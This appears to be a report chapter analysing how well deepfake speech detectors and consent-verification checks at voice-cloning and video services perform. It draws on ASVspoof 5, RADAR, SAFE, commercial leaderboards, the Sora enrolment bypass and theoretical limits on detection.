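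The competitions test whether a recording is genuine human speech ("bona fide"), and some also test whether it is in the claimed speaker's voice. Neither test helps much with screening a generator's output, which is always synthetic. A perfect system for the combined test would reject both a flawless imitation of a famous singer and a stranger's voice, but an output check has to tell the two apart.

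The combined test is much closer to what a company needs when it checks uploads. Suppose a voice-cloning service asks each customer for a recorded statement of consent, and someone who wants to copy the singer submits one made with an existing clone of her voice. The service has to establish that the speech is genuine and that the speaker is the singer. If it checks only the speaker's identity, a good clone will pass.

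### The design of ASVspoof 5

Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) helped to organise the fifth competition, which they analyse in *ASVspoof 5*. The competition drew submissions from 53 teams in 2024. It used audiobook readings in English by nearly 2,000 volunteers, each with their own microphone and room, whereas earlier editions used about 100 speakers recorded in studio conditions. The main evaluation set has 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 spoofed ones, and none of its speakers appear in the training data.

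The organisers call each method of producing spoofed speech an attack. The evaluation set has 16 attacks, all different from those in the training data. Nine of them turn text into speech in the target's voice or convert one person's voice into another's. The other seven are adversarial attacks, which add a perturbation computed to mislead the spoofing detector, the speaker verification system or both. Contributors also tuned their attacks against stand-in detectors before the competition, according to an earlier overview by Wang, Delgado and colleagues, *ASVspoof 5* (2024). This makes the test harder than one using synthetic speech straight from a generator.

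There were two tracks. In Track 1, a system only had to separate genuine speech from spoofed speech. In Track 2, it also received a sample of the claimed speaker's voice and had to reject both spoofed speech and genuine speech by anyone else.

Each track had a closed and an open condition. In the closed condition, teams could train their spoofing detectors only on the competition's own data. In the open condition, they could add other data and start from a pretrained speech model, as long as nothing overlapped with the evaluation set. Such a model is a large network that has already learned general patterns from huge amounts of speech, and teams train it further to spot fakes.

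### How the organisers weighed errors

Earlier competitions ranked detectors by equal error rate. For Track 1 of ASVspoof 5, the organisers replaced it with a detection cost:

cost = *β* × (share of genuine recordings rejected) + (share of spoofed recordings accepted)

The weight *β* depends on how common spoofing is and how much damage each error does. The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings are spoofed and that accepting a spoofed recording does ten times as much damage as rejecting a genuine one. Out of 1,000 recordings, 950 would then be genuine and 50 spoofed. Rejecting all the genuine ones would do 950 units of damage, and accepting all the spoofed ones would do 500, so *β* is 950/500, or 1.90.

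A detector that accepts every recording has a cost of 1, so one with a cost close to 1 is hardly better than no detector. A detector that rejects every recording has a cost of 1.90. One that rejects 5% of genuine recordings and accepts 10% of spoofed ones has a cost of 0.195. Swapping the two percentages raises the cost to 0.24.

The ASVspoof organisers call a rejected genuine recording a "miss" and an accepted spoofed recording a "false alarm", because they treat genuine speech as the thing to be detected. Many other papers on fake speech use the terms the other way round. An ASVspoof "miss" therefore resembles a generator blocking a legitimate request, rather than failing to block a real person's likeness.

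A service that used such a detector would need to set its own weight. If only one upload in 1,000 were spoofed and the damage from each type of error stayed the same, *β* would be about 100, and the service would have to let many more doubtful recordings through.

### What helped and what did harm

Pretrained speech models helped a lot. The clearest evidence comes from the combined task in Track 2, where one team, T45, won both conditions with the same type of speaker verification model. Its cost was 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.07 in the open one, where it built its spoofing detectors on a pretrained model. The Track 2 cost also covers a third error, accepting another person's genuine speech, but a system that accepts everything still has a cost of 1. T45's cost in the open condition was therefore 93% lower than with no check at all. The next four teams in that condition had costs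 between 0.11 and 0.14.

Most of that improvement came from catching spoofed speech, since speaker verification was already fairly good at rejecting ordinary impostors. The organisers' verification system had an equal error rate of 5% when the impostors were other people talking, and a much higher rate when they used spoofed speech. The top teams typically combined several spoofing detectors with just one or two speaker models, so they seem to have reached the same conclusion.

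Track 1 also showed large gains over older detectors. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports an equal error rate of 2.59% for the best open system, compared with 29.12% for AASIST, an established detector that the organisers provided as a baseline. AASIST had performed well in earlier competitions, so its poor result indicates that the new recordings were much harder to classify.

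Adversarial attacks did the most harm where training data were limited. In the closed condition of Track 1, perturbations aimed at the spoofing detector substantially raised the typical cost. Those aimed at speaker verification raised it less, as expected, because Track 1 did not include speaker verification. In Track 2, they raised the typical cost by more than 0.1. Adversarial attacks were generally harder to detect than ordinary ones even with pretrained models, though these models greatly narrowed the gap.

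Neural compression was the most difficult kind of processing. Ordinary formats such as MP3 discard sounds that listeners hardly notice, while a neural codec encodes speech with one neural network and rebuilds it with another. On speech compressed this way, the best closed system in Track 1 had a cost of 0.35 and the second-best 0.55. The three best open systems stayed below 0.2, but the median for the top half of open submissions was 0.26, higher than for other kinds of compression.

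The likely reason is that rebuilding speech with a neural network leaves traces like those of synthetic speech, even when a real person spoke. Some participants questioned whether the competition's definition of spoofed speech still made sense. The organisers counted a recording as spoofed only if it was made by speech synthesis or voice conversion, but they accept that the distinction is getting harder to make. This matters for consent recordings because a customer whose phone or calling app cleans up speech with a neural network could be rejected for sounding artificial.

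The hardest attack to detect in the closed condition was one of the oldest, which joins short pieces of recorded speech and predates neural synthesis. Among the attacks that the organisers singled out, two modern voice-cloning systems were the easiest to detect. All eight attacks in the training set were neural, so the detectors in the closed condition had probably learned to detect traces that the older method doesn't leave.

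In the open condition, the old method was among the easiest attacks to detect, presumably because the pretrained models had learned more about how natural speech sounds in general. The hardest was a ready-made voice-cloning system, with a cost of 0.33. A detector's results against the latest generators therefore don't reliably predict its results against older ones, and a change in training can reverse which attacks are difficult.

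### A good detector with a useless threshold

The costs reported so far are minimum costs, which the organisers calculated by using the correct answers to choose the best threshold for each system. A service can't do that, because it doesn't know which of its uploads are spoofed. The organisers therefore also calculated an actual cost, using a threshold fixed before anyone saw the evaluation data. The difference between the two reflects calibration, which is how well a detector's scores support decisions at a threshold chosen in advance.

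The fixed threshold is based on each score being a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording would be if it were genuine than if it were spoofed. A score of 0 favours neither. Under the organisers' assumptions, accepting a recording is the better choice whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1/1.90, or about 0.53. The natural logarithm of 0.53 is about −0.64, so the threshold is a score of −0.64.

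T45 had the lowest minimum cost in the open condition of Track 1, so it separated genuine from spoofed speech better than any other system there. But its scores were between 0 and 1 and were probably meant as probabilities. The fixed threshold was −0.64, so T45 would accept every recording, including all the fakes. Wang and colleagues found that it also did no better than accepting or rejecting every recording at a wide range of other thresholds.

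This was mostly a problem of units, and the organisers fixed it by replacing each score *y* with log(*y*/(1 − *y*)), which turns 0.9 into 2.2 and 0.1 into −2.2. A threshold of −0.64 corresponds to about 0.34 on T45's original scale. The conversion greatly reduced the system's detection cost and brought it closer to the lowest that any rescaling could achieve.

Blaming T45 for this would be unfair, because the organisers encouraged properly scaled scores but did not require them, and rescaling could not have changed a team's rank. Team T27 calibrated its scores anyway. It scored 0.2 on a measure where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than tossing a coin, while some other top systems scored close to 1. In the closed condition, too, the system with the lowest minimum cost did not have the lowest actual cost.

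So a buyer can't judge a detector by its equal error rate alone. The rate measures how well the detector's scores separate genuine recordings from spoofed ones, but the buyer still has to set the threshold. To set it well, the buyer will need labelled recordings that resemble the service's actual uploads.

Calibration also can't fix a detector whose scores for real and fake speech overlap more for one group of people than for another. In *What You Train Is What You Get*, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) trained 384 detectors on ASVspoof 5 recordings with different proportions of men and women. For 31 of the 32 attacks in the database, the gender with fewer training recordings had the higher error rate. None of six ways of adjusting the threshold changed the average gap of 1.3 percentage points in equal error rate, even when the researchers chose the threshold using the correct answers.

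That last result is a useful warning, even though it is true almost by definition, because an equal error rate depends only on the scores, not on the threshold in use. In earlier work by the same group, separate thresholds for men and women cut the difference in false alarms by 54 to 75% when the training data were balanced. When the data were unbalanced, separate thresholds made another measure of fairness worse. To protect men and women equally, a service has to start with the training data.

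### The same detectors on other recordings

The organisers invited the five best teams from the open condition of Track 1 to run their systems on recordings from other datasets. Four accepted, but T45 did not take part. Each test had 3,000 genuine and 3,000 spoofed recordings. These are the equal error rates:

| Test recordings | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
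| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| Celebrities and politicians | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

With one exception, every error rate on recordings from outside ASVspoof 5 was above 10%. The other ASVspoof recordings are older, so better fakes can't explain the high error rates. The organisers conclude that current detectors adapt too closely to the sound of particular datasets and the kinds of fakes in them.

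The last row is the most relevant to identity filters because it covers the sort of people who would be on a protected list. It comes from In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of 58 celebrities and politicians from social networks and video platforms. The four systems' error rates were 1.6 to 4.4 times as high on these recordings as on ASVspoof 5. The gap could be larger in practice, because an equal error rate assumes the ideal threshold for each set of recordings, and a service would have to use one threshold for everything.

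A second experiment suggests that fakes of famous voices aren't inherently hard to detect. The organisers trained one type of detector on seven combinations of three ASVspoof datasets and tried each version on fourteen test sets. The best version had an error rate of 12.7% on all fourteen sets together, but only 2.0% on In-the-Wild. Its rates on the other sets ranged from 1.6% to 25.9%. More training data didn't always help, since the best version wasn't the one trained on all three datasets.

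### RADAR and SAFE

Two other competitions tested detectors under conditions closer to everyday use. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one whose organisers put genuine and synthetic recordings through simulations of the processing that recorded speech undergoes online, such as compression, background music and changes in volume. The final test had 102,726 recordings from six language groups, including Singapore English, Taiwanese Mandarin and Vietnamese. The synthetic ones came from ten current speech generators, five of them commercial.

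The best of the 22 teams in the final had an equal error rate of 5.10%. At that rate, a detector would reject about 2,550 of the 50,000 genuine recordings and accept about 2,690 of the 52,726 synthetic ones. This is a strong result on unfamiliar languages and generators, especially as the teams had only eight days and one attempt per day. An older open detector, trained on ASVspoof 2019 and used without adaptation, had an error rate of 42.6%, not far from the 50% that guessing would produce.

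Results on practice data did not reliably predict results in the final. One team had an error rate of 1.27% on the English practice recordings, by far the lowest, but 5.67% in the final, which put it second. Another rose from tenth place to third. The practice recordings came from a public dataset, with simpler processing and older generators than those in the final.

RADAR tested only whether systems could detect synthetic speech. The organisers made about 43% of the synthetic recordings with the five commercial generators, using the companies' stock voices and not cloning anyone. The results therefore don't show how well a system would verify that a consent recording came from the right person.

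The other competition, SAFE, gave participants much less information. As Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025) report in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, the twelve teams in the main round never saw the test recordings and didn't know where they came from. They submitted their software, and the organisers ran it. Each system also had to label every recording as real or generated, so a badly chosen threshold lowered a team's score.

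There were three tasks. The first used unmodified synthetic speech from 13 generators, the second used synthetic speech after common processing such as compression, and the third used synthetic speech that the organisers had deliberately altered to disguise its origin. The genuine recordings were the same each time. These are the results of the best team:

| Synthetic speech | Fakes caught | Genuine recordings accepted | Balanced accuracy |
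|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 79% | 95% | 0.87 |
| Processed | 67% | 93% | 0.80 |
| Disguised | 39% | 92% | 0.66 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two percentages, so guessing would score 0.5. The best detector caught less than 40% of the disguised fakes. Anyone who submits a cloned voice as proof of consent has a reason to disguise it, so the third row may be the most realistic for consent checks.

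Even the first row overstates how well a detector would perform in use. Teams could submit up to five times a day, and after each attempt they saw their accuracy on part of the test. The winner's balanced accuracy rose from 0.52 on its first attempt to 0.87, and no team scored 0.65 or more on its first attempt. A service that installs a detector doesn't get this feedback, because nobody tells it which of the recordings it accepted were fake.

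Error rates on genuine speech varied widely. The winner accepted 95% of all genuine recordings in the first task, but its score on a collection of Arabic speech implies that it labelled about 55% of the genuine recordings in it as synthetic. Another team caught 86% of the fakes in that task but accepted only 49% of the genuine recordings. It argued that missing a fake usually does more harm than a false alarm. That may be right for a newsroom with time to investigate each warning, but a consumer service couldn't turn away half of its honest customers.

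### Commercial detectors and public test data

Commercial detectors have since had much lower reported error rates on ASVspoof 5 recordings. Most of the figures come from a leaderboard introduced in *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), which compares detectors on fourteen existing public datasets. It tests whether speech is synthetic, not who is speaking. In the first published results, the three commercial systems had equal error rates of 9.9%, 16.0% and 16.3% on ASVspoof 5.

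Detectors improved very quickly after that. The leaderboard's own page, Speech DF Arena (2025), lists 99.55% accuracy on the same data for a commercial system submitted in October 2025. The system is from Resemble AI, whose earlier detector had the 16.3% error rate. *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a copy of the leaderboard that gives the new system's error rate as 0.45%, along with 0.38% for a detector from Modulate (2026) and 0.79% for one from Hiya. By November 2026, Selvarajan and colleagues had reported 0.71% for a new version from Whispeak, down from 9.9%. Their own company, Neural Defend, achieved 0.14% on the full evaluation set, with 521 errors in 680,774 recordings.

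The newest systems also lose less accuracy when a single threshold is used for all the recordings. The leaderboard calculates an average of the fourteen error rates, each at its own ideal threshold, and a pooled rate at one shared threshold. After a revision, the older Whispeak system had an average of about 3% and a pooled rate of 8.06%. Modulate's rates are 1.1% and 1.6%, which suggests that its scores mean much the same thing across datasets. The two rates aren't perfectly comparable, because large datasets count for more in the pooled one.

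Some of this progress could come from the test data being public. Anyone can now download the ASVspoof 5 evaluation recordings with the correct answers. If a company trained its detector on them, even by accident, the detector would do very well on the leaderboard without being any better at catching new fakes. Outsiders can't check whether a proprietary system was trained this way, and the leaderboard doesn't document which ASVspoof 5 recordings it uses. None of this is evidence that any company has trained on the answers.

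Better training data is a more innocent explanation for much of the gain. Lin and colleagues built a detector using only open datasets, including the official training parts of several of the leaderboard's datasets. One of these was ASVspoof 5, whose evaluation attacks differ from its training attacks. The first version had an error rate of 19.7% on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data. Balancing the training data and adding more genuine speech reduced it to 13.6%. When the researchers then added background noise, echoes, gaps and various kinds of compression to the training recordings, the error rate fell to 1.4%.

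A detector can therefore get most of the way from 16% to below 1% without having seen the test recordings. But the public test may still have helped, because the added compression included MP3, several telephone formats and the neural codec that had caused the most trouble in ASVspoof 5. Once organisers publish how they processed their recordings, developers can prepare for those conditions. This is legitimate and makes detectors better at handling them, but it also makes the old test easier than unfamiliar recordings.

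The results on the other public datasets also vary too much for a detector to have memorised the answers to all of them. On the hardest dataset, from a 2022 Chinese competition, the same three commercial detectors had error rates of 5.1%, 10.0% and 12.1%.

Tests that keep the answers secret offer a better comparison. DFBench's *The Speech Deepfake Detection Benchmark 2025* (2025) uses unseen recordings so that nobody can tune a detector to them. Resemble AI came first with 96.7% accuracy, correctly classifying 98.9% of the fakes and 94.4% of the genuine recordings. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* tests detectors on modern commercial voice clones, and on it Resemble AI scored 98.05% and Whispeak 97.70%.

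Resemble AI's detector gave wrong answers 3.3% of the time in one test and about 2% in the other, roughly four to seven times its error rate on the ASVspoof 5 data. This ratio can't isolate the effect of public test data, because the recordings differ in difficulty and the company may have submitted different versions of its detector. But familiarity with the test probably explains part of the latest drop in error rate, from a few percent to below 1%. It can't explain most of the improvement since the first leaderboard, because an error rate of 2 or 3% on unseen recordings is far better than 16%.

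The test set isn't completely secret, though. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) names three public speech collections that Podonos used to build it. Detectors may well have been trained on some of those voices, which would make the genuine recordings easier to recognise.

Other detectors did much worse on the same clones. An open model trained on ASVspoof 5 was right 56.8% of the time and labelled 69% of genuine recordings as fake. The commercial provider Reality Defender, whose system had a 5.5% error rate in the ASVspoof 5 competition, missed only 3.6% of the fakes but flagged 53.7% of the genuine speech. This imbalance may come from a badly set threshold, as it did with T45, and the company might be able to correct it easily. Without a correction, a service that used the detector to check consent recordings would reject more than half of its honest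 speakers.

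## Checking that the person in an upload has agreed

Under an opt-in rule, a company blocks the likeness of everyone who hasn't enrolled. It no longer has to decide who is famous, but it has to verify each person's identity so that nobody enrols someone else, much as a bank does when a customer opens an account online.

Enrolment usually starts with the user filming their face or reading something aloud. Software runs a liveness check, which tests whether a live person, rather than a recording or synthetic video, is in front of the camera or microphone. If the user passes, the company stores the face or voice with a record of who may use it. Later requests refer to the stored likeness, so the generator only has to look up the permission. If the brother in the birthday example had enrolled and given his sister permission, she could use his stored likeness without any software having to recognise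 him. But if she uploaded a photo of him instead, the company would have to recognise him before it could find his consent record.

### Live, the right person, and willing

The company has to establish three separate claims: that the person is live, that the likeness is theirs, and that they have agreed to this use of it.

*Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that shows how a company can test the first two. The researchers work for PatientDesk AI, which sells a Turkish voice generator. For its closest copies of a voice, called professional clones, the speaker must read a random sentence aloud in the browser. There are about three million possible sentences and each expires after 15 minutes, so an old recording of the speaker will almost certainly contain the wrong words. A speech recogniser checks the words, and another model compares the voice with the recordings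 the customer uploaded.

The random sentence is good evidence that the speech is new, but a generator can produce new speech too. PatientDesk AI blocks its own service from reading out any sentence currently in use as a challenge, but it can't impose this rule on other generators. A service needs a spoofing detector to stop synthetic speech from elsewhere, and the best team in the SAFE competition caught fewer than 40% of disguised fakes.

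At the threshold PatientDesk AI uses, the voice comparison rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of impostors. Those error rates would be too high for checking a reading against a protected list of 10,000 voices, but here the software compares each reading with only one person.

But the test had only 13 speakers, so its 2,460 comparisons between different people came from just 78 pairs. A real impostor, such as the speaker's brother, might also sound more like him than a random stranger does. Only 84 comparisons were between recordings of the same person. One rejection among those would be 1.2%, so the 0.5% can't come from simply counting rejections.

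Enrolling a face can be harder to secure than cloning a voice from uploads. PatientDesk AI can compare the live reading with the uploaded recordings, but an app that creates the likeness from the enrolment video has no separate upload to compare it with. Unless the company asks for an identity document or already has a reference photo, the app will accept any face that passes the liveness check.

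Agreement is the hardest claim to verify, because a recorded statement shows what someone said but not whether they had a real choice. A live person with the right voice may have read the consent statement without understanding what the clone was for, or because an employer insisted.

### The test of Sora's enrolment check

When OpenAI launched the Sora app on September 30, 2025, users had to follow a series of instructions to authenticate themselves before they could enrol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). The company Reality Defender said it got past this check within 24 hours while posing as other people. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME's *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* that it succeeded with every likeness it tried. It impersonated chief executives and entertainers, the kind of people a protected list should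 cover.

Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it stood to gain from this result. In *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours*, its chief executive, Colman, writes that the company's detector flagged all the fakes with more than 95% confidence, and ends by inviting readers to try it. He doesn't say how many genuine enrolment videos it would also have flagged, and in the Podonos voice benchmark the company's detector labelled more than half of the genuine recordings as fake.

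The company did not publish a full test protocol or say how many attempts it made. If it made five, a check that stopped 40% of such attempts would still let all five through about 8% of the time, so getting through every time in a short test doesn't prove that the check never worked. But an impostor only has to succeed once, so even a check that stopped 40% of attempts would have been far too weak.

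OpenAI didn't deny the result. It told TIME that the researchers had built "a sophisticated deepfake system" to get around the protections, and that it was continually strengthening Sora against this kind of misuse. In Ostrovsky's article, Colman argued that "any smart 10th grader" could figure out the tools his company had used. The published evidence isn't enough to tell who was right about how hard the protections were to get around. Even if OpenAI was right, its answer is not very reassuring, because deepfake tools that take skill today tend to become easier to use.

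It is unclear what OpenAI changed afterwards. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had guardrails "intended to ensure" that enrolled people had consented to the use of their face and voice, but it didn't describe any change to the enrolment check or give an error rate. It set stricter content limits for videos made from photos of family and friends than for videos of people who had enrolled. For the photos, it had only the user's word that the people shown had consented. The stricter limits seem right, since a user with weaker proof of consent should be able to do less with the likeness.

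The feature disappeared with the Sora app in April 2026, and OpenAI said it wouldn't support video generation in ChatGPT either, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). OpenAI said it closed the app to narrow its focus and free up staff and computing power, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), so the closure isn't evidence about enrolment either way. Nobody can now repeat the test to find out whether OpenAI had fixed the weakness.

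### How many voice services ask for more than a ticked box

Outsiders have tested the consent checks on voice-cloning services more than once. In March 2025 the American nonprofit Consumer Reports published a review of six services, in which its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. Four of the services (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) required only a ticked box or a similar statement that the user had the right to clone the voice, according to *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Descript and Resemble AI also required the user to speak a specific phrase.

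Some news reports gave a worse count. NBC Miami reported that the researchers easily got past Resemble AI's check too, and that only Descript's was somewhat effective. The two counts are compatible because four companies had no technical check and a fifth had one that didn't work well. Neither count is an estimate for the whole industry, since Consumer Reports picked cheap or free products that represented a range of practices.

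Four of the six services, including Descript, which had the best consent check, also let people open an account with no more than a name or an email address. Consumer Reports wanted companies to collect credit card details as well, so that investigators could trace a fraudulent recording to a customer. Those details wouldn't show that the speaker had agreed.

Whether a service checks for consent can also depend on the price of the plan. When Proof News tested voice-cloning services for *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* in 2024, it used the $5 version of ElevenLabs. The company pointed out that its professional version, which cost $99 a month, required a voice check.

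In April 2026 Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and the video company VEED to ask how they verified consent. In her letter to ElevenLabs (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), she also asked for three numbers that outsiders would need to judge the checks: how many attempts at cloning without consent the company had detected, how many of those it caught only after the clone existed, and the success rate of its block on cloning certain public figures.

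A later test focused on Speechify. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at UCLA, asks the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate the company. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and of a public figure who hadn't licensed their voice. They allege that Speechify showed users a script to read but didn't check the reading, so in practice consent still depended on a ticked box. The complaint comes from an advocacy group rather than a neutral auditor, but its claim is specific and a regulator could easily check it.

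Speechify has since tightened its consent check for developers who build on its technology. They used to send a consent form with a name and an email address, but now have to complete a "consent challenge" meant to prove the speaker agreed, according to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. Speechify has rejected requests that use the old form since September 23, 2026, about two months after the complaint. The new rules cover the developer interface, so it's unclear whether Speechify also changed the consumer product that the students tested.

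### What the companies describe now

The clearest current descriptions of these checks come from PatientDesk AI and ElevenLabs, whose help page *Voice cloning* covers both of its cloning products. Google Cloud's *Voice cloning* and *HeyGen Voice* (2026), a paper on the voices in HeyGen's talking videos, give less detail.

| Product | What has to happen before cloning |
|---|---|
| PatientDesk AI, instant clone | The user states that the speaker consented |
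| PatientDesk AI, professional clone | The speaker also reads a random sentence, and software compares the voice with the uploads |
| ElevenLabs, instant clone | The user passes a voice check |
| ElevenLabs, professional clone | The speaker reads a prompt within ten seconds, and software compares the voice with the uploads |
| HeyGen | The speaker gives "verified consent" |
| Speechify, for developers | The speaker completes a consent challenge |
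| Google Cloud | The customer applies for access |

The entry for ElevenLabs' instant clones is uncertain. The company's help page describes a voice check for both instant and professional clones, but its safety page mentions one only for professional clones. ElevenLabs may have extended the check since it wrote the safety page, or the help page may overstate which clones are checked. According to the help page, verification can't guarantee that a recording belongs to the requester, only that the requester "was present and actively participating".

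ElevenLabs lets customers make professional clones only of their own voice, even if someone else has agreed to be cloned. This makes the check much simpler, because the customer and the speaker have to be the same person. The rule is inconvenient for audiobook producers, who have to ask a willing narrator to make the clone and share it.

PatientDesk AI and ElevenLabs both say they apply their strictest check to the product that copies a voice most closely. But an instant clone may be good enough to fool a worried grandmother on a short phone call. Few companies are as open about the gaps in their safeguards as Saygili and colleagues. They acknowledge that the user's statement is the only safeguard against misuse of their instant clones, and they plan to add live verification. They also say they have no watermark yet and no special policy for public figures.

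Google Cloud instead limits who can use the tool. That should keep out most casual fraudsters, but an approved customer could still upload a recording of someone who never agreed.

### What a perfect check would leave open

Suppose a service could tell with certainty that the right person was present and said yes. People could still object to what happened next.

Many people consent to the use of their likeness without imagining how others will use it. Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?* recalls that after Sora's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed surprise that people "don’t want their cameo to say offensive things". These people had enrolled voluntarily, so a better liveness check wouldn't have helped them.

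Two voice actors have made a similar complaint about Lovo. They said the company had turned recordings they made for one-off jobs into reusable voices, according to a summary by its competitor Resemble AI (2026). If they are right, the recordings were genuine and the actors had agreed to make them, but for a different purpose. A court might have decided whether that was lawful, but Lovo filed for bankruptcy and a judge put the case on hold in June 2026.

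It would help to have a more precise consent record that names the accounts that may use a voice, the kind of project and an end date. Software can enforce an account name or a date almost perfectly, but a condition such as "nothing embarrassing" depends on what the finished video shows. To enforce it, the company needs a classifier that examines each output, and this will miss some violations and block some harmless videos. A company that uses opt-in therefore still has to filter outputs, and must also check them against each person's conditions.

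Some people also change their minds after agreeing. HeyGen lets anyone whose voice it has cloned ask the company to remove the clone at any time. Removal stops new recordings on its platform, but customers can still use files they have already downloaded.

A strict check also shuts out some people who are entitled to enrol. ElevenLabs gives customers five attempts at its timed reading, which is plenty for most people. If someone with a stammer failed 90% of attempts, they would fail all five about 59% of the time. Allowing more attempts helps both honest customers and impostors. At PatientDesk AI's error rate, and if attempts were independent, an impostor's chance of passing would rise from 0.45% with one attempt to about 2.2% with five.

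People who have already lost their voice to illness have the most to gain from a clone made from old recordings, but they can't read a new sentence in that voice. A husband can't make a professional clone for his wife on ElevenLabs either, because the company doesn't accept consent given by someone else. After five failed attempts, a customer can ask the company's staff to verify the voice manually. Staff could look at medical letters or talk to the family, which takes longer and costs more but is probably the only fair way to handle such cases.

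People with disabilities need protection from impersonation as much as anyone, so dropping the check for them would be a poor solution. In *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026), a design study with deaf and hard-of-hearing people, participants worried about others cloning their voices without consent and about how companies would store and use the clones. They asked for explicit consent, openness about when a voice is synthetic, and a way to hold someone responsible for misuse.

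## Whether detection can keep pace with generation

A service that accepts recorded consent statements has to recognise cloned voices, and the clones keep getting better. Newspapers and social networks have the same problem with fake videos. According to a well-known argument, detectors of synthetic media will eventually stop working. The argument combines a theorem with a prediction about generators.

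### The argument that detection must fail

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Generators produce pictures, videos and speech that are more and more like real ones.
2. A detector has nothing to go on except the differences that remain.
3. So detectors will get worse until they do no better than guessing.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves how the remaining differences between human and generated text limit a detector. The proof holds for any two sources of data, so it also applies to real and generated photos.

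The proof uses two quantities. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated picture a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much a source of generated pictures differs from a source of real ones. It is the largest gap between the two in how often any feature, or combination of features, occurs. If 30% of generated portraits have mismatched earrings and 10% of real ones do, TV is at least 0.2. TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same picture.

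For every possible detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Being flagged by a detector is a feature of a picture, so the share of fakes it flags can exceed the share of real pictures it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of real pictures can catch at most 21% of fakes. Averaging this limit over all false-alarm rates gives the formula. For a TV of 0.2, the highest possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55, and catching 90% of fakes with 1% false alarms requires a TV of at least 0.89.

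Sadasivan and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that generators will keep closing the gap, and they support this assumption with two experiments on text. In the first, they trained small models of different sizes on an artificial language for which they could calculate TV exactly. In the second, they compared text from the web with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model. Larger models came closer to the original in both experiments. To make the GPT-2 estimate feasible, they sorted all words and word fragments into five groups, which hides most of the differences. The downward trend in TV is therefore better evidence than the values.

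### Why detectors can still work

The limit applies to one sample at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can often examine many samples from the same source. Suppose generated and real pictures differ only in one feature, which appears in 55% of generated pictures and 45% of real ones. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1, and the best guess from one picture is right 55% of the time. With 100 independent pictures from the same source, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time, and with 400, about 98%.

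Chakraborty and colleagues proved that enough samples make it possible to distinguish AI output from human output unless their distributions are identical. The number of samples required can grow with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions, so halving that distance may quadruple the number needed. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, also considers the original conclusion too pessimistic because it does not account for the number and length of samples.

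This helps anyone investigating an account with hundreds of posts. It helps less when a newspaper has a single photo, or when a voice service asks for ten seconds of speech. A longer recording helps, but all of it comes from one speaker in one room, so a minute of speech contains less independent evidence than sixty separate one-second recordings.

Today's image generators also seem to be far from the limit. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud et al., 2026) reports on a contest with 108,750 real images and 185,750 generated ones from 42 generators. The organisers supplied training images from 20 open generators and kept images from most of the best models, including Google's Nano Banana 2, for the tests. The winning team's detector had an AUROC of 0.997 on unmodified images and 0.972 on images the organisers had compressed, blurred or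 otherwise distorted.

Because the theorem limits every detector, a high score sets a minimum on how much the two sources differ. Rearranging the formula gives TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)), so an AUROC of 0.997 means a TV of at least 0.92. For the distorted images, the TV is at least 0.76. Some of that difference could come from how the organisers collected the images, although they matched the resolution and compression of the two groups to prevent this.

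Software can detect fakes from traces that people can't see. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to judge muted five-second clips of people speaking. The volunteers labelled 25% of the clips that the open model LTX 2.3 had made from a starting picture as fake, but they also labelled 24% of the real clips as fake. Three detectors had AUROCs of about 0.80 to 0.84 on generated clips of this kind.

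### Why a better likeness should be easier to match

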